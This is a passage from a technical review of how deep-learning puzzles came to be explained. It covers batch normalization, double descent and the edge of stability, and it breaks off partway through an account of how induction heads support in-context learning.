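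They traced the limit on the learning rate to signals that grow from layer to layer. In the unnormalized network, one large update could make the signals in the deep layers explode. Normalization resets their scale at every layer. Normalizing only the final layer allowed learning rates up to 0.03 and recovered about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy.

However, *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) found that high learning rates matter only in some conditions. In a 16-layer residual network trained with small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, and far below the highest stable rate in both cases. The normalized network still did better. The two results are compatible if normalization has more than one benefit, since unstable signals are much more likely to limit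 a 110-layer network than a 16-layer one.

### Weights whose size doesn't matter

Batch normalization also makes a unit's normalized values independent of the scale of its incoming weights, a property called scale invariance. If all those weights double, the four values in the first example become 6, 18, 22 and 34. Their mean and standard deviation also double, to 20 and 10, so the normalized values don't change. Ioffe and Szegedy had noticed this property, and van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what it implies for training.

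Doubling a normalized layer's weights leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient. Because the weight vector is also twice as long, a step changes its direction only a quarter as much. The size of that change depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Weight decay keeps the weights short, which keeps the effective rate from falling towards zero. It doesn't make the layer's function simpler, which is what engineers had assumed it did.

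Scale invariance also helps explain why high learning rates are safe. Since changing the length of the weights has no effect on the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to them, and every gradient step makes them longer. If the weights have length 1 and a large step has length 3, their new squared length is 1 + 9 = 10. The effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the squared length, so it drops to a tenth of its previous value. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) used this effect to prove convergence.

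With weight decay of strength λ, the growth and shrinkage of the weights eventually balance. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the effective rate at that point as √(2ηλ), so halving the learning rate η and doubling λ should leave training unchanged. Van Laarhoven had already tested this kind of prediction on CIFAR-10, where the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ for SGD, as the theory predicted, and to √λ for Adam.

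Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, derived the prediction that training a scale-invariant network with weight decay and a constant learning rate is equivalent to training it without weight decay at a rate that grows exponentially. Such a schedule would ruin training in an ordinary network. Without momentum, the rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² per step. With an original learning rate η of 0.1 and weight decay λ of 0.0005, that is about 0.01% per step, or 22,000-fold over 100,000 steps.

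Scale invariance also leaves the smoothness explanation open to the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised about sharpness. Multiplying a normalized layer's weights by ten cuts the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights to a hundredth without changing the network's predictions, so some of the measured smoothness could reflect only the size of the weights.

Kaifeng Lyu, Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora (2022) connected scale invariance to sharpness, which they measured after rescaling the weights to length 1. Weight decay shortens the weights and so raises the effective learning rate until training reaches the edge of stability. They proved that, near a minimum, full-batch gradient descent then drifts towards solutions with lower sharpness. This could explain why normalized networks generalize well, but only if flatter solutions generalize better, which researchers still dispute.

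### Why very deep networks train

De and Smith explained why batch normalization also makes it possible to train residual networks with hundreds of layers. Each block in these networks adds the output of a small branch to the block's own input. Without normalization, the branch's output initially has the same variance as the input, so the variance doubles at every block. Normalization inside the branch keeps the variance it adds at about 1, so the total after 99 blocks is only about 100. The next branch then contributes about 1% of the variance of its block's output, so the block passes its input on almost unchanged, and a deep network of such blocks initially behaves like a much shallower one.

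If this is the reason, shrinking the branches by other means should work equally well. De and Smith removed normalization and multiplied each branch by a single trainable number. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
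| Block outputs divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The last row is a control in which dividing by √2 stops the variance from growing but leaves each branch as influential as the skip connection. The deepest network still failed, so keeping the signals at a stable size is not enough. A starting multiplier of 1 divided by the square root of the number of blocks was small enough, as theory predicted.

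This account also resolves the apparent conflict with Yang's result. Normalization makes gradients explode in deep networks without skip connections but limits their growth in networks with skip connections.

### Networks without normalization

The multiplier only partly replaced batch normalization. With batches of up to about 1,000, De and Smith's unnormalized networks reached a lower training loss than normalized ones but did slightly worse on test images. This suggests that normalization also acts as a regularizer, probably because each example's output depends on which other examples are randomly drawn into its batch. With larger batches, the normalized networks also trained better.

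In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues, including De and Smith, set out to replace each of batch normalization's functions separately. They scaled down the residual branches, standardized the weights to stop the average signal from drifting, and added other regularizers. To make large batches usable, they clipped any gradient that was too large relative to its weights. Their largest network reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. This shows that none of the benefit requires batch statistics, but scale invariance may still be necessary, because standardizing the weights also produces it.

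Jiachen Zhu and colleagues (2025) noticed that layer normalization in transformers often acts like an S-shaped curve that squashes extreme values, so they replaced it with tanh(αx), where α is a trainable number. Transformers for images, text and other data trained about as well as before, mostly without retuning. But the replacement worked poorly in place of batch normalization in older convolutional networks, so the two kinds of normalization evidently do different jobs.

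### One name for several effects

Batch normalization probably has no single explanation, because it has several effects. It scales down the outputs of residual branches, makes the effective learning rate adjust automatically, and adds noise that depends on the batch. The first effect requires skip connections, the second would occur in any scale-invariant network, and the third disappears when the batch is the whole training set. Because researchers looked for one cause, their explanations seem to conflict more than they do. But nobody has combined them into a theory that predicts how much each effect contributes in a given network, and the 2025 and 2026 work described here doesn't attempt this.

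The spread of transformers also made the question less urgent. Layer normalization works within each example, so language models don't have the noise from other examples or the switch to fixed averages after training, and engineers who train them have little reason to finish explaining either effect. Scale invariance still matters, however. *Position*, the 2025 critique of generalization measures, uses Li and Arora's equivalence to inflate a network's weights without changing its test error, which exposes a flaw in measures that depend on the weights' size.

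The first report of batch normalization, in February 2015, included a candidate explanation that later failed. The puzzle gained recognition with Rahimi's speech in December 2017. Van Laarhoven had already supplied a model explanation and a successful test for the effective learning rate in June 2017. This part is arguably settled, since later researchers build on it without dispute. A tested explanation of why very deep residual networks train followed in February 2020, five years after the first report and about two after recognition. As of October 2026, more than 11 years after the first report and nearly nine after recognition, no tested explanation covers the benefits of batch normalization as a whole.

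## Double descent: named in 2018, seen in 1989

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of a model's size: it falls as the model gains parameters, then rises when there are too many. In double descent, the rise ends in a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Past this threshold, test error falls again, sometimes below the bottom of the U.

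In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern and found it in several kinds of model. Their clearest case was a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training the last layer is a linear regression on random features of the input. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits and, when many solutions fitted the data, chose the one with the smallest norm. With fewer than 10,000 features, test error followed the U-shaped curve. With exactly 10,000, the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more, the error fell below the lowest point of the U, and a version with infinitely many features did best.

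They suggested that a larger model has more ways to fit the same data, including smoother ones with smaller weights. In an example with ten data points, the scaled norm of the fitted weights fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points became smoother.

They also trained both layers of small networks on 4,000 digits. The peak came when the number of parameters equalled the number of examples times the number of classes, or 40,000, which took about 50 hidden units. It was easy to miss because small networks often got stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers started each network below this threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step, the results varied more but still showed the pattern.

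### Thirty years under another name

The pattern was already well documented. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when F. Vallet and two co-authors found the peak in smallest-norm linear regression on artificial data. They kept the model fixed and varied the number of training examples, so their error peaked when there were as many examples as parameters. In 1990, Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, for very large models of this kind, performance improves as soon as one moves away from that point. In 2000, Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like Belkin's.

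These researchers called the effect peaking, according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022). The different name and horizontal axis made the early work hard to find, and the 1989 and 1990 papers appeared in physics journals.

Belkin and colleagues give other reasons why statisticians missed double descent. Classical statistics usually assumed a small, fixed set of features, and people who used richer models almost always regularized them, which flattens the peak. Engineers stopped training neural networks when test error stopped improving, which has a similar effect. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar add in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that statisticians often measured error on the original training inputs with newly drawn labels. A model that interpolates, whatever its size, returns the old noisy label at each of those inputs, so this error cannot fall a second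 time.

Researchers also had little reason to care about the peak, which looked like a problem with a known fix because Vallet's group had already shown that regularization helps. They became interested in the other side of the peak only when large networks that fit all their training data became common and they wanted to know why those networks worked.

### Deep networks and wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the pattern in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. In their best-known experiment, they made 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong and trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked at an intermediate width, then fell again as width increased towards the standard 64.

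*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) summarizes Nakkiran's results as showing that double descent is most prominent with added label noise (wrong labels) and weaker with early stopping. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise raised the peak and moved it towards larger models, and that some deep networks had no peak.

Double descent can also occur over training time, with the test error of a single network falling, rising and then falling again. In experiments with 20% of the labels wrong, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found this only in networks wide enough to fit the training set. Narrower networks showed no second descent within 4,000 passes through the training set.

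In a third version, the number of training examples changes while the network stays the same. Extra examples can make a network perform worse if they bring it closer to its threshold, and *Deep Double Descent* identifies conditions in which even four times as many examples do not help.

Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity to cover all three versions of double descent. The Alignment Newsletter explains it as the largest training set on which a given training procedure gets the training error down to a small value (the researchers used 0.1). They conjectured that test error peaks when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. A wider network or longer training raises the complexity, while more data raises the complexity at which the peak occurs. The conjecture organizes the results well but doesn't explain why error peaks there, and finding a network's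 complexity requires training it repeatedly.

### The calculation for linear regression

In linear regression, theorists can calculate the whole curve. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, start with the simplest case, in which the features are independent and equally variable and the target is a linear function of them plus noise. Let g be the number of parameters per training example, s² the variance of the noise, and r² the squared length of the true list of coefficients. For large datasets, the expected squared error on new examples, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

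s² × g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

s²/(g − 1) + r² × (1 − 1/g) when g is above 1

The terms with s² are the variance, the error caused by fitting noise. The term with r² is the bias, the part of the true pattern that the model would miss even without noise. The table uses s² = 1 and r² = 5. Its last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. It uses Hastie and colleagues' formula with the best λ.

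| Parameters per example (g) | Variance | Bias | Total error | Total with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.11 |

At g = 1 the variance is infinite. Only one set of weights fits the data there, and it has to reproduce the noise however large the weights become. Suppose the only weight that can fit an error of 1 belongs to a feature whose value in that example is 0.1. The weight has to change by 10, which makes the prediction wrong by 10 for a new example in which the feature equals 1.

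With more parameters than examples, the model can spread the noise over many weights. Suppose one training example contains an error of 1 and has k features, each randomly 1 or −1. The smallest-norm solution fits the error by changing every weight by 1/k. On a new example, the effects of these changes mostly cancel, so the prediction typically shifts by 1/√k, which is 0.5 with four features and 0.1 with a hundred. The variance therefore falls as the model grows, even though the model still fits all the noise in its training data.

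The bias grows because the smallest-norm solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs. With twice as many parameters as examples, these inputs span only half the dimensions of the parameter space, so the solution misses half the squared signal.

The same table shows that more data can increase error, as Nakkiran found in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). A model with 110 parameters has an error of 3.5 with 55 examples, 10.45 with 100, and 1 with 220.

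This simplest case reproduces the peak but not the advantage of very large models. Past the threshold, the error reaches a low of about 3.47 at g = 1.8 and then climbs towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. The advantage of size depends on the structure of the data, and Hastie and colleagues found two changes that can make the overparameterized side better. In one, the model initially lacks some relevant features, whose effects act as noise until the model includes them. In the other, every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the target. Adding features then averages out the measurement noise, so error keeps falling as the model grows.

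### Regularization and benign overfitting

The ridge column has no peak. The best penalty is λ = s²g/r², so noisier data need a stronger penalty. Engineers don't know s² or r², but Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests the model on examples left out of the fit, does equally well on large datasets. This explains why well-tuned models seldom show double descent.

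Some models can fit noisy labels exactly, without a penalty, and still predict almost as well as possible. Peter Bartlett and colleagues (2020) called this benign overfitting and worked out when it happens in smallest-norm regression. The data must vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the pattern, and weakly in many others, which absorb the noise. There must be many more weak directions than examples. With 100 examples, 5 strong directions and 10,000 equally weak ones, the noise adds an error of roughly 6% of its variance (5/100 + 100/10,000).

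The weak directions act as a ridge penalty. Hastie and colleagues likewise found that, in the hidden-variable case, the best penalty shrinks to zero when the model is very large. Benign overfitting thus partly answers the older question of why networks that memorize noise can generalize, but it relies on a fixed set of features with the right pattern of variation.

### Two ways of adding parameters

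Curth and colleagues argue that double descent outside deep learning comes from plotting two different ways of adding parameters on one axis. Belkin and colleagues' experiments included decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so at that limit Belkin and colleagues added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, error followed the usual U-shaped curve or levelled off as they added leaves, and kept falling as they added trees. The second descent began where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

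In linear regression the switch is less obvious. Curth and colleagues proved that, past the threshold, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into as many combinations as there are examples, without using the labels, and then fitting one coefficient to each combination. Extra features improve the combinations but don't add fitted coefficients.

They therefore replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, which measures how strongly predictions depend on individual training labels. To calculate it, they squared the weight that a prediction gives to each label, added up the squares, averaged the sums over test inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples. A method that averages the 5 nearest of 1,000 examples gives each a weight of 0.2, so the squares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is 200. Past the threshold this number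 falls, and when they plotted error against it, the double descent curves folded back into a U shape.

The argument is convincing for trees, where the experimenters chose the switch. For linear regression, it describes the same result in a different way, because anyone who keeps adding features and takes the smallest-norm solution will pass through the peak. Curth and colleagues call their account complementary to the earlier calculations and leave open whether it extends to deep networks.

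### Large language models

Jeffares and van der Schaar base their doubts about double descent in language models on studies by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in which it generally doesn't appear. They say it is also generally absent from a 2022 study of image transformers and suggest that regularization may be the reason.

The amount of data is probably another. Hoffmann's best-known model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. If linear regression is any guide, g is 0.05 and the variance is about 5% of the noise, far from the peak. Transformers can still show double descent, as Nakkiran and colleagues found. The evidence is also indirect, because these studies were not designed to look for a peak, and Belkin and colleagues warn that testing widely spaced model sizes can miss one.

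### What the linear account leaves out

The calculation by Hastie and colleagues assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features. They connect the two cases through very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, but warn that learning the features could significantly change the results. The theory also doesn't predict where the peak occurs in a deep network. Belkin's rule of examples times classes implies that fitting ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, yet the Inception network that fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels had far fewer.

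The calculation describes only the finished solution, so it can't explain double descent over training time. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz (2020) attributed this form to parts of a network that learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve. They eliminated it in convolutional networks by adjusting each layer's learning rate.

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) attributes the effect to the data instead. It analyses a linear model in which some useful features take a long time to learn, and predicts a second descent only when there is enough label noise. ResNet-18 networks behaved as predicted, and the effect vanished when the researchers removed the directions in which the images vary least, which are the slowest to learn. Both accounts identify something that controls whether the effect occurs, but neither predicts when the peak will appear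 in a new network or how high it will be.

Recent work has added to these explanations without uniting them. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which analyses double descent together with grokking, found a second descent over time in a ResNet-18 trained on wrong labels, but not in one trained on clean labels. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson attributes the second descent to compressibility, since larger models fit the training data about equally well but can have shorter descriptions. He shows the same curve in a linear model and a ResNet-18, but this doesn't establish that the ResNet-18 is compressible for the same reason as the linear model.

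Double descent was first reported in 1989 and gained recognition with Belkin's preprint in December 2018. Opper's group had a model explanation by 1990, one year after the first report and 28 years before recognition. The linear account became a tested explanation of the peak in December 2019, 30 years after the first report and one year after recognition, when Nakkiran's experiments confirmed that label noise strengthens the peak in deep networks and early stopping weakens it. The explanation is settled for linear regression but, as of October 2026, remains unsettled for deep networks, at least 37 years after the first report and nearly eight after recognition.

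## The edge of stability: from observation to a predictive account

The edge of stability had a tested explanation about 18 months after it was named, whereas double descent went decades without a name. It occurs in the simplest kind of training, full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the sharpness climbs during such training, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, it levels off at or just above that value. In this regime, which they called the edge of stability, the loss jumps up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones.

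They found it in eleven small networks, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with two loss functions, and in a transformer language model and standard image classifiers. In one experiment they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness, which had been level at 200, immediately began to rise again and levelled off at 300. Training was evidently still pushing the sharpness up, and something that depended on the learning rate was holding it down.

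A small enough learning rate would avoid the edge of stability but make training very slow. In one image classifier, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if nothing limited it. Keeping it below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,600 steps, compared with 329 steps at a rate of 0.16.

### The conflict with textbook theory

The Descent Lemma guarantees that if the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least

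η × (2 − ηℓ)/2 × (length of the gradient)²

With η = 0.01 and ℓ = 100, the guaranteed decrease is 0.005 times the squared gradient norm. It falls to zero at ℓ = 200, and above 200 the loss may rise. Training on a parabola would diverge above this threshold, yet real networks spend thousands of steps at or just above it.

Convergence proofs that rely on this lemma therefore don't apply to ordinary training. A common rule sets the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness, so the rate shrinks as the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues found that training was much faster when they kept the rate at its starting value, even though the loss then often went up.

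### Earlier signs

Several groups had seen parts of this before. In 2018, Chen Xing and colleagues noticed that full-batch gradient descent bounces between the walls of a valley in the loss. Lei Wu and colleagues argued the same year that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, and one of their tables showed solutions with sharpness close to 2/η. Their argument explains why the final sharpness can't exceed this limit, but not why it ends up so close to it.

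Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues studied mini-batch training. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018), they found that sharpness rises early in training and that steps soon start to overshoot the minimum along the sharpest direction. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they conjectured that sharpness grows until training is about to become unstable, which for full-batch training means a sharpness of 2/η. They ran no full-batch experiments, so they never saw the plateau.

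Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues came closest to the mechanism in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). They started training at learning rates above 2/λ₀, which is too high for the initial sharpness, λ₀. The loss first shot up, but the network then often reached a flatter region and trained normally. They called this the catapult effect and solved a simplified model of it for very wide networks. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that the network's output grows until it is large enough to change the curvature, which then falls until training is stable at that learning rate. For ReLU networks, the highest usable rate was about 12/λ₀, so with an initial sharpness of 20, catapults would occur at rates between 0.1 and 0.6.

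A catapult happens once, at the start of training. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the edge of stability might be an endless series of small catapults, because progressive sharpening keeps bringing the network back to the threshold.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) worked out the mechanism in *Self-Stabilization*. In a simple picture, the loss surface is a valley that gets narrower as you move along it. If x is your distance from the valley floor, z is your position along the valley, and S(z) is the curvature across the valley at z, then being off the floor adds ½S(z)x² to the loss. The slope of this term across the valley is S(z)x, which changes sign when you jump to the opposite wall, so these pushes largely cancel over two steps. Its slope along the valley is ½S′(z)x², which has the same sign on both walls, so each step also moves you a little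 towards the wider part of the valley, where the sharpness is lower.

This push comes from a third-order term in the loss, which contains two factors of x and one of z. The standard analysis stops at second order, so it misses this term. Sanjeev Arora, Zhiyuan Li and Abhishek Panigrahi had used a third-order expansion a few months earlier in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*. Their analysis covered a variant of gradient descent that divides each gradient by its length, and it applied only close to the minima. Damian and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient descent throughout training.

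Their simplest version has two variables, x and the excess sharpness y, which is the sharpness minus 2/η:

new x = −(1 + ηy) × x

new y = y + η × (α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. With η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, the threshold is 200, the sharpness rises by 1 per step when x is tiny, and the two effects balance when |x| = 0.01. The table shows one cycle starting from a small oscillation.

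| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Loss added by the oscillation (x²/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 200.0 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 209.5 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | 0.0104 | 216.3 | 0.0109 |
| 28 | 0.0257 | 197.3 | 0.0662 |
| 35 | 0.0077 | 176.9 | 0.0059 |
| 60 | 0.0003 | 200.4 | below 0.0001 |

For the first 20 steps, the sharpness is above the threshold and the oscillation grows, as it would on a parabola. Around step 20 the oscillation passes 0.01 and begins to lower the sharpness faster than training raises it. By step 28 the sharpness is below 200, but the oscillation is at its largest, so the sharpness keeps falling until step 35. The oscillation then dies away, the sharpness climbs by about 1 per step, and a new cycle starts around step 60. The loss spikes in the middle of the cycle and recovers without any change to the settings.

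Damian and colleagues tested a fuller version, in which α and β change during training, on a perceptron, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. It accurately predicted the loss and the sharpness. After a few cycles, the networks settled into a steady oscillation of size √(2α/β), the balance point. In the long run, training behaved as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

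The theory covers only periods when a single eigenvalue is at the threshold, and it assumes that the sharpness tends to rise. A month later, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzed a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

### The central flow

Usually several eigenvalues reach the threshold during training. The oscillations along their eigenvectors then affect one another and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, averaging over the back-and-forth motion gives a smooth curve, the central flow, along which the weights w move according to

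rate of change of w = −η × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

The second term is a penalty on sharpness, and its strength depends on σ², the variance of the oscillation. The sharpness stays exactly at 2/η only if σ² equals 2α/β. In the example above, this value is 0.0001, which corresponds to an oscillation of 0.01, the same balance point as before. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine the matrix uniquely.

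"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tested the central flow on six architectures: a plain convolutional network, a residual network, an image transformer, a sequence transformer and two other sequence models. The tests covered two loss functions and three training algorithms: gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all parameters. In the image transformer, the sharpness reached its threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, drifted steadily away from them.

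The central flow also predicted the average loss and, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the variance of the oscillation in each direction. These predictions are better evidence for the method than its match to the plateau, because its derivation assumes the plateau. Self-stabilization explains why the plateau exists.

In simplified RMSProp, oscillation enlarges the gradients, which shrinks the steps until the average step size settles at 2 divided by the current sharpness, the largest stable value. Raising the learning rate setting then strengthens the penalty on sharpness rather than directly lengthening the steps. The stronger penalty often slows training at first but leads to flatter regions where longer steps are possible. Removing the penalty from the equations made training slower in the long run.

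The match got worse at high learning rates, after large spikes in the loss, and in networks with ReLU units, which bend too abruptly for the third-order expansion to capture. It was also often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. The derivation isn't a proof, and computing the flow takes so much compute that the tests used small networks. Cohen and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scales, because others have seen the edge of stability on ImageNet and in translation models, with no noticeable differences at those scales.

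### Adam and mini-batches

The 2024 equations didn't cover optimizers with momentum, such as Adam. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay). On a small perceptron trained with AdamW, the central flow followed the actual weights more closely than an equation that ignored the oscillations.

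They also connected several rival descriptions. Some of the newer equations track the size of the oscillation as it changes, whereas the central flow assumes that it adjusts instantly. *Edge Flow* (2026), which takes the first approach, reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the threshold. Regis and Chewi derived both kinds of equation from a function that Litman introduced in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026). For two successive settings of the weights, w and w′, the function is

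loss(w) + loss(w′) − (distance between w and w′)²/(2η)

If the weights alternate between x and −x on a parabola with curvature S, this equals (S − 2/η)x², which changes sign at the threshold S = 2/η.

All of this concerns full-batch training. With mini-batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Theorists know more about which minima are stable under mini-batch noise. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can only lower the stability threshold, and that the threshold is already close to the full-batch value at moderate batch sizes. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a stricter condition for minima that fit every example, requiring the sum of all the eigenvalues, not just the largest, to be at most 2/η.

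These results describe only where training can end. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) describes the path training takes, using equations for the average weights and their spread. These equations include the central flow as a limiting case and add corrections for batch noise. But no one has yet shown that such equations can predict the training of a large language model with Adam and mini-batches.

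### Why the sharpness rises

Both Damian's paper and the central flow paper take progressive sharpening as given, and the central flow paper calls it "theoretically unexplained". The two-weight network from the debate over flat minima, with loss ½(ab − 1)², suggests how it can happen. If both weights equal s, the sharpness is s² + |2s² − 1|. As training raises s from 0.1 to 1, the sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and then rises to 2. It rises because each weight multiplies the effect of a change in the other. In 2022, theorists proved that sharpness rises in certain two-layer networks. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarizes this and later work, including a 2025 analysis of a two-layer linear network that covers the early fall, the rise and the edge of stability together.

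*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) shows a different cause of rising sharpness. It proves that, from certain starting points, the classifier's sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. This happens because training moves some examples closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most. The loss has a curvature of 0.25 for an example on the boundary and 0.045 for one with a margin of 3.

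Neither calculation comes close to predicting the 350-fold rise in the image classifier. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it grows with the amount of training data, the depth of the network and the batch size. A tested explanation would have to calculate the rise from these quantities.

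### Why the plateau was easier to explain

Researchers explained the plateau quickly, partly because Cohen and colleagues had described it precisely. They identified one measurable quantity and a threshold known from textbooks, and their basic experiment needed only 5,000 small images. The experiment had no mini-batch noise, so the pattern was easy to see. Theorists could check a proposed mechanism step by step against a real network.

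But the same paper named progressive sharpening, and researchers measure it with the same quantity, in experiments that need equally little compute. The plateau was probably easier to explain because it depends mainly on the training algorithm. Self-stabilization occurs with many kinds of loss, provided the sharpness tends to rise, so Damian and colleagues could explain the plateau without knowing how a network represents images or text. Explaining the rise also requires describing the network and its data, which is much harder to do in a few equations.

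Wu and colleagues first reported the plateau in their 2018 table. It gained recognition in March 2021, when Cohen and colleagues also offered the comparison with catapults as a candidate explanation. Arora, Li and Panigrahi provided a model explanation in May 2022. Self-stabilization became a tested explanation in September 2022, four years after the first report and 18 months after recognition. It has arguably been settled for full-batch gradient descent since 2026, eight years after the first report and five after recognition, because newer accounts build on it and Regis and Chewi have reconciled the main ones. It remains unsettled for mini-batch training and for Adam at scale.

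Progressive sharpening was first reported in July 2018 and gained recognition through the same March 2021 paper. Model explanations for two-layer networks followed in 2022, four years after the first report and one after recognition. As of late 2026, progressive sharpening has no tested explanation for realistic networks, so the case is censored at eight years from the first report and more than five from recognition.

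## In-context learning and induction heads: a mechanism found early, an origin still debated

In-context learning occurs when a language model performs a task better because its prompt contains examples of that task. The model's parameters don't change, since training has already ended. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most likely next word, although the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities.

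GPT-2 showed in-context learning in February 2019, but with poor results. The effect gained recognition in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in its prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, which usually meant 10 to 100 examples. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones. The gains were surprising because GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

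Theorists could explain the plateau at the edge of stability without describing the data, but in-context learning also depends on the architecture and the training text. A full explanation has to cover what the network computes when it uses the examples in its prompt, why training produces that computation, and why it works on tasks that weren't in the training data.

### How an induction head works

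In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the computation in small transformers that had at most two layers and contained only attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which operate separately. At every position in the text, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, gives most weight to the closest matches, and adds their values to the information at the current position.

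An induction head completes the sequence A B … A with B, with help from a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attends to the previous position and copies its token, so each position then also carries the token that came before it. For the sequence A B C A, this gives

| Position | Token | Preceding token, added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
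| 4 | A | C |

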